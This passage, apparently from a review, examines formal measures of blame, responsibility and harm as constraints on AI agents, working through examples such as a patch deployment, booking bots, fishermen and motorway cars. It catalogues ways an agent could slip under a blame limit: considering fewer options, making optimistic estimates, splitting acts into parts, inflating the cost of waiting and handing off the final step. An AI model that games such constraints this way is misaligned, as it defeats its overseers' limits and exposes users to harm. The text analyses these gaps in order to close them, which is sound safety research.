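The verdict flips when N is about 53, even though the patch, the risk and the agent's beliefs stay the same. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require only that N be larger than the cost of any available act, so adding an expensive option can change the verdict even if the agent would never choose it. For example, if the agent could also rebuild the whole system at a cost of 500, N would have to exceed 500, and the score for deploying would rise to about .077, which changes the verdict on the patch.

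Someone therefore has to choose N, and the people who might choose it have different interests. The developer and the company benefit from a small N because it makes the expense of caution a better excuse. Customers who would suffer the outage benefit from a large N. A regulator could fix N for a class of decisions, or researchers could estimate it from blame ratings. For example, if people blame an agent a fifth less when the safer option costs 20 more, N is 100. But researchers would need new ratings for each kind of decision, because N varies with the situation.

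Who bears the cost also matters. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and few people would blame him for refusing. The 20 in the patch case is the company's money, which is a much weaker excuse for putting customers at risk, but the formula treats both costs alike.

### Scoring lower without being safer

The score is the highest across all the alternatives, so it depends on which alternatives the agent has considered. Suppose the agent could install the patch on a few servers first, with a .03 chance of an outage and an extra cost of 2. Compared with that option, deploying everywhere scores .0665 even with N at 40, and the limit forbids it. An agent that never considers the partial release scores .04 and can deploy everywhere, so the limit is looser for agents that search less for safer options.

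Optimism has the same effect. If the agent estimates the risk of deploying at .06 instead of .10, its score with N at 100 falls from .064 to .032. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge a drunk driver who honestly believes he is safe to drive by more reasonable probabilities than his own. A company could do the same for an agent by taking both the estimates and the list of options from a separate system with no stake in finishing the task.

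An agent could also divide the patch into two parts that each raise the chance of an outage by .04. If each part would cost 20 to postpone, each scores .032 and passes. The company would have to score whole plans to prevent this. The agent could instead raise the cost of waiting by filling the next morning with other work. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) addresses a related problem in agents that learn by trial and error, which may avoid a norm instead of complying with it. Its method separates cases in which outside events defeat the norm from cases in which the agent is responsible.

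A strict limit can also leave the agent with no permitted option. Suppose the patch closes a security hole, and the chance of a break-in overnight is .12 if the agent waits and .02 if it deploys. Waiting then scores .10 for a break-in, with no discount, because deploying costs less than waiting. With N at 100, both options are over the limit. A penalty would still let the agent choose. If an outage and a break-in are equally bad, it should deploy, since deploying scores .064 and waiting scores .10.

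### When the harm would happen anyway

The most serious loophole appears when several agents can cause the same harm. Suppose ten AI agents working for different customers are each about to send a burst of requests to a booking site, and any one burst will crash it. Each agent is certain that the others will go ahead, so its own burst does not raise the chance of a crash. Each agent's degree of blameworthiness is therefore 0, and the limit allows all ten to proceed.

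Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is a little better, at 1/10 for each agent, but it keeps falling as more agents join in.

A stricter definition of responsibility makes the problem worse. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes two factories that each hold 20 kilograms of a pollutant, enough for either to break the environmental rule. Neither factory can guarantee compliance alone, because the other might dump its pollutant. If responsibility requires the power to prevent the violation whatever others do, nobody is responsible, even when only one factory dumps. The paper studies whether adding further levels of responsibility can ensure that someone is responsible.

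Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note this difficulty in the case of fishermen who together destroy a fish stock. If each fisherman justifiably expects all the others to overfish, each may be left with almost no blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggested treating the fishermen as a single agent, but left open how to divide the blame among them.

### Blame for the group, then for its members

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) turned that suggestion into a formula. It compares the actual chance of the harm with the chance if members of the group had coordinated, then applies the same discount for cost, which now includes the cost of coordinating. In the paper's version of the story, 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish die out if ten or more overfish. The group is highly blameworthy if the fishermen could easily have agreed on a system of fines, but hardly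 blameworthy if no two of them speak the same language.

The Shapley value then divides the group's blame among its members. Friedenberg and Halpern show that it is the only method that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the whole group's blame, renaming the agents must not change them, and an agent that contributes more to the blame of every possible group must not get a smaller share.

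The ten booking agents could have avoided the crash if all of them had held back. If agreeing to do so would have had no downside, the group's score is 1. No smaller group could have prevented the crash, so each agent gets an equal share of .10. That is above the limit of .05, so the limit now forbids each burst, which is an improvement on a score of 0.

With 21 agents, however, each share is .048, so all of them can crash the site without exceeding the limit. The shares are this small because they must add up to the group's blame. Friedenberg and Halpern's method therefore closes the loophole only for small groups.

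The discount for coordination is another weakness, because a developer could lower its agents' scores by giving them no way to communicate. If coordinating the ten agents would cost 60 and N is 100, the group's score falls to .40 and each share to .04. Fishermen can hardly help speaking different languages, but a developer chooses whether its agents can communicate.

A better rule would apply the limit to the group's score, which is .40 or 1 here, both far above .05. This works if one company runs all ten agents and can hold them back. If the agents belong to ten companies, someone would have to set a limit that binds all ten.

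Friedenberg and Halpern's other main example is more encouraging. A committee of seven needs four yes votes to pass a bill that everyone agrees would be good. One member thinks each of the others has a 60 per cent chance of voting yes, and that any *n* members could raise everyone's chance by 5*n* percentage points by applying social pressure, at a cost of 100 each. Changing her own vote to yes would cost another 2,000. If she votes no and the bill fails, her blame score is about .073. A member with the same beliefs and costs who votes yes scores .022. A limit of .05 would therefore forbid the harmful no vote and allow the yes vote.

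The member who votes yes still carries some blame because she could have put pressure on the others. That is reasonable for a committee voting on something clearly good, but it could be counterproductive for three software agents reviewing a deletion. A company uses several reviewers to get independent opinions, and penalizing them based on this blame score would give them a reason to lobby one another.

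### Making causation a second test

Another response is to penalise an agent for causing harm as well as for making it more likely. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) objects that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's approach can leave nobody responsible when two assassins shoot a victim, each certain that the other will shoot too. Under his definition, responsibility depends first on whether the agent could have made the harm less likely. If no option would have done so, it depends on whether the agent could have reduced the chance that its own act would *cause* the harm.

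The order of the two tests matters, as Beckers shows with a bomb that explodes if either of two switches is on. An assassin who controls the second switch thinks there is a .6 chance that someone else will turn on the first. If he turns his on, an explosion is certain, but he has only a .4 chance of causing it, because he counts as a cause only if the first switch stays off. If he leaves his off, he has a .6 chance of counting as a cause, because one of the detonators that the first switch activates works only when the second is off. An agent that only minimised its chance of causing an explosion would therefore turn the second switch on, which makes an explosion certain.

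Beckers combines the two tests in a degree of responsibility:

degree = rise in the chance of the harm + α × rise in the chance of causing it

α sets how much causation counts. The agent's choice is compared with the option that makes the harm least likely. If several options tie, the comparison uses the one least likely to cause the harm. An agent is responsible only if it actually caused the harm, so a constraint has to calculate the degree of responsibility by assuming that the agent will cause the harm.

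No booking agent raises the chance of a crash, but each one's chance of being one of the causes rises from 0 to 1, so its degree is α whether there are ten agents or a thousand. If the company sets α above .05, the limit forbids every burst. This measure handles large groups better than the Shapley value does.

Beckers leaves the value of α open, so choosing it raises much the same dispute as choosing N. His measure also has no term for cost, which he considers relevant to blame rather than to responsibility. The patch scores at least .08, so the limit forbids it however much waiting costs. If an agent is sure that another agent's burst will crash the site first, it expects to cause nothing and scores 0. Beckers says that an assassin whose bullet arrives too late is not responsible for the death, but that his act is still blameworthy. A constraint would therefore need a separate rule against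 attempts.

### Penalising harm

A constraint could also leave blame aside and aim at harm itself. *Counterfactual harm*, which compares an act with a default action such as giving a patient no treatment, counts only the cases in which the person would have been better off under the default, and weights them by their probability. The agent then maximises:

value of an action = its ordinary value − λ × expected harm

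where λ sets how strongly the agent avoids harm. Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both leave 80 per cent alive, so choosing Treatment 2 over Treatment 1 carries no blameworthiness for a death. But Treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered without it, 10 per cent of the total, and Treatment 1 kills nobody. Any λ above 0 makes the agent prefer Treatment 1, as doctors do.

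A harm penalty also differs from ordinary caution. In another of the paper's examples, an AI assistant manages Alice's $80 investment, whose return averages $100 but varies widely. The assistant can multiply her stake by up to 20, make a trade that adds a certain $10, or cancel the investment. An assistant that maximises the average return multiplies the stake by 20 and risks enormous losses. One that penalises variation never makes the $10 trade, and with a strong enough penalty it cuts her stake or cancels the investment. One that penalises harm either multiplies the stake or makes the $10 trade, depending on the penalty's strength, and never lowers her expected return.

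The paper also applies the idea to a statistical model of the drug aripiprazole, fitted to trial data. Slightly lowering the dose from the most effective level cut expected harm by 90 per cent and the effect on symptoms by only 2 per cent. With λ at 100, the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. These results come from a model, not patients, but they are a good argument for putting the penalty into the objective, so that the optimisation can find choices that greatly reduce harm for a small loss of benefit.

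A theorem in the same paper covers any training objective that depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome, including a learned score for human approval. Under mild conditions, the environment can change so that the action that scores best on the objective does needless harm, even after the agent is retrained. An agent can avoid this by using a causal model of what would have happened otherwise. The theorem does not establish how likely such a change is, but it suggests that an agent needs to learn what it would be causing, even if it has been taught which outcomes people condemn.

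If the default is doing nothing and another agent would cause the same harm anyway, the simple version of this measure is 0, as is the degree of blameworthiness. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* avoids that result by building on the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. It says that an act harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than a default level of welfare, and if a different act would have led to a better outcome with certain facts held fixed. In one example, a military drone mistakes a refugee camp for the neighbouring rebel camp and bombs it. Under this definition, the drone harmed the refugees even though the rebels were about to kill them all.

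In the paper's example of an autonomous car, whether the car strictly harms its driver, Bob, depends on which options the model includes. The car finds a stationary vehicle ahead and can either hit it or swerve into a fence, which would injure Bob less severely. Swerving harms Bob, but not in the paper's strict sense, because the only alternative was worse. Bob objects that the car could have alerted him and he would have steered clear. If the model includes that option, swerving strictly harms him. The manufacturer designed the car to consider only the first two options, so a constraint that relied on those two would never detect the strict harm.

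The two papers disagree about defaults. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* points out that if harm is measured against a default action, an agent can do no harm by taking that action. A doctor who follows the guidelines and triggers a rare allergic reaction would not have harmed the patient. *Counterfactual harm* replies that the other paper's definition finds harm in harmless actions and is too hard to compute except in small models, so it can't be used for the dosing problem. The second objection matters more for a constraint, because an agent has to calculate the penalty before it acts. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) extends the definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* to amounts of harm.

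### Learning the numbers from human choices

All these proposals need a source of probabilities and values. Hammond and Belle tried to learn them from records of decisions, assuming that people choose an option more often the better they expect its results to be. They tested the method in three settings.

The first used 100,000 artificial records of decisions about lung cancer. The program learned the recommended strategy well. When the result was the wrong treatment, it assigned a blameworthiness of .013 to relying on the less accurate of two diagnostic tests and .000 to relying on the more accurate one.

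The second used a game in which more than 1,000 people allocated tasks to virtual workers. The results gave little support to the central assumption. How often players used a strategy had no obvious relation to how happy they were with the result, and the values the program learned closely tracked how common each outcome was. Hammond and Belle suggest that players may have misreported their strategies or not played long enough to find good ones. Either problem could also affect real records.

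For the third, they ran a small survey about runaway trolleys. Participants chose between doing nothing, flipping a switch, pushing someone onto the track and sacrificing themselves, with different people in danger. The program's most likely choice matched the majority's in all 30 situations. When the chance that the agent's own family was on the side track rose from .3 to .6, the agent's blameworthiness for their deaths if it flipped the switch rose from .264 to .554. Its blameworthiness for letting 100 strangers die on the main track fell from .153 to .110.

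That last change shows a partiality that is understandable in a parent, but few people would want an AI agent, which has no family, to inherit it from the data. The program also learned what people would do rather than whom they would blame. Hammond and Belle checked that the scores moved in sensible directions and acknowledged that a proper test would need a large survey of opinion. They also set N by hand, at 1 in most cases and .762 in one.

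### Cars that share responsibility

Much recent work on building responsibility into an agent's choices concerns movement and traffic, where the options are few and the harms are easy to define. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) measures how much one agent's movement restricts the movements open to others. In a simulated crowd, an agent tries out a range of accelerations and directions and picks the combination that restricts others least. The paper calls using such measures in planning "promising but under-explored".

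*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) studies agents that weigh responsibility against reward. In one example, two autonomous cars approach a snowy junction and crash if neither stops. A car that brakes may still fail to stop, with probability .2 for the first car and .6 for the second. If neither brakes, Mu and Najib calculate how likely the crash would have been had neither, one or both cars braked, then use the Shapley value to divide the avoidable part of that probability between the cars. The first car's responsibility is .64 and the second's is .24.

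The first car gets more responsibility because it was better able to stop. That seems fair after a crash, but a penalty based on it could reward the manufacturer for fitting worse brakes. If the first car's brakes were as poor as the second's, the same method would halve its responsibility to .32, even though the chance of a crash when both cars brake would triple from .12 to .36.

Because Mu and Najib assume that agents outside a group do their best to prevent the harm, no agent can escape responsibility on the grounds that others are certain to cause it. The ten booking agents would each get 1/10, as they did from Friedenberg and Halpern, and the figure would again shrink as the group grew. Mu and Najib also give a method for finding equilibria when agents care about both reward and responsibility. In an equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy.

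The most complete implementation is for automated cars joining a motorway among human drivers. *CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) estimates how much risk of a serious outcome each automated car's action adds, compared with a safe reference policy. During training, cars responsible for more avoidable risk have to reduce it more, within what they can achieve. In simulated heavy traffic, the method's success rate was 66 per cent higher than the best competing method's, and its crash rate was 56 per cent lower than the lowest among competing methods.

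These gains are large, but the system includes several other new components, so the headline figures do not isolate the effect of responsibility. The cars calculate responsibility only during training. On the road they follow the policies they learned, and nothing checks each manoeuvre against a responsibility limit. The score guides learning but does not represent anyone's opinion of who is to blame, so it may be a good engineering tool even if people would disagree with it.

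### Instructions without a formula

General-purpose agents face far more varied choices than a car joining a motorway. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh several factors, including how causally distant Claude would be from a harm. It describes these factors in words, without a score, and keeps firm rules for some especially serious cases.

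The standard scores do not reflect causal distance, since they give every necessary link in a chain a degree of responsibility of 1. The constitution's approach is closer to how people judge an executor and an instigator, although in the murder stories an extra step had little or no effect on blame. The approach also allows for intention, duty and trust, which a modeller would otherwise have to turn into numbers.

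But an agent can increase its distance from a harm by handing the final step to another agent. Scoring every link as 1 keeps this from lowering the agent's blame score, whereas a verbal instruction depends on the model treating the handoff as unimportant. A verbal instruction is also harder to check. If the patch agent breaches a limit of .05, an auditor can repeat the calculation and find the wrong input, but finding out whether a model gives causal distance too much weight requires testing it on many similar cases. A developer could combine the two approaches by letting the model use its own judgment but requiring it to stop for human review whenever a simple score exceeds a threshold.

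### Whether to match human blame or correct it

Someone who sets such a threshold must decide whether it should follow the blame people would assign. Friedenberg and Halpern call their definitions both descriptive and prescriptive. They planned experiments to test whether people's judgements follow the formula, but thought it might be a useful guide even if the match isn't exact.

The main argument for matching an agent's limits to human blame judgments is that people have to live with the agent's decisions. They can predict an agent more easily if it avoids what they would condemn, and they have more reason to accept limits that reflect their own standards. Negligence law also relies on what a reasonable person would do, so an agent with a very different standard could expose its owner to liability.

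However, human blame includes effects that few people would defend, such as the influence of bad luck. This influence may do less damage in a constraint than in an audit. Suppose people give the patch agent a blame rating of 80 after an outage and 0 otherwise. Over many deployments, the agent's average rating is 8 if it acts at once and 1.6 if it waits. An agent trained on these ratings would learn that waiting is safer, even though each rating depends on luck. The method fails for rare disasters, because an agent that has never caused one in training has received no blame for one.

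Leniency towards machines is more dangerous because averaging the ratings does not remove it. Under a blame limit of 50 based on Carro and Lagnado's ratings, a human would have to refuse an order to hack a bank (rated 87), but an AI could obey it (rated 47). The developer could avoid this by using the ratings for a human in the same role. The limit would still match human judgement, but would hold the AI to the standard people apply to one another.

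The strongest objection to correcting human blame judgments is that whoever makes the corrections may benefit from them. People blamed the developer heavily in the bank story, and a developer could easily dismiss that blame as bias and remove it. Similarly, a company might call one society's weights for intention and harm a mistake because another society's weights are easier to satisfy.

A developer should therefore have to publish and explain each departure from human ratings, and test whether people accept it when they can compare cases. Letting people compare cases roughly halved the effect of luck on blame. Researchers could show people the human and the AI hacking the same bank on the same orders. If the 40-point gap closed, the developer would have good grounds for removing it from the constraint. If the gap remained, the developer could still choose the stricter standard, but could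 not claim to be correcting a mistake that people would recognise in their own judgments.
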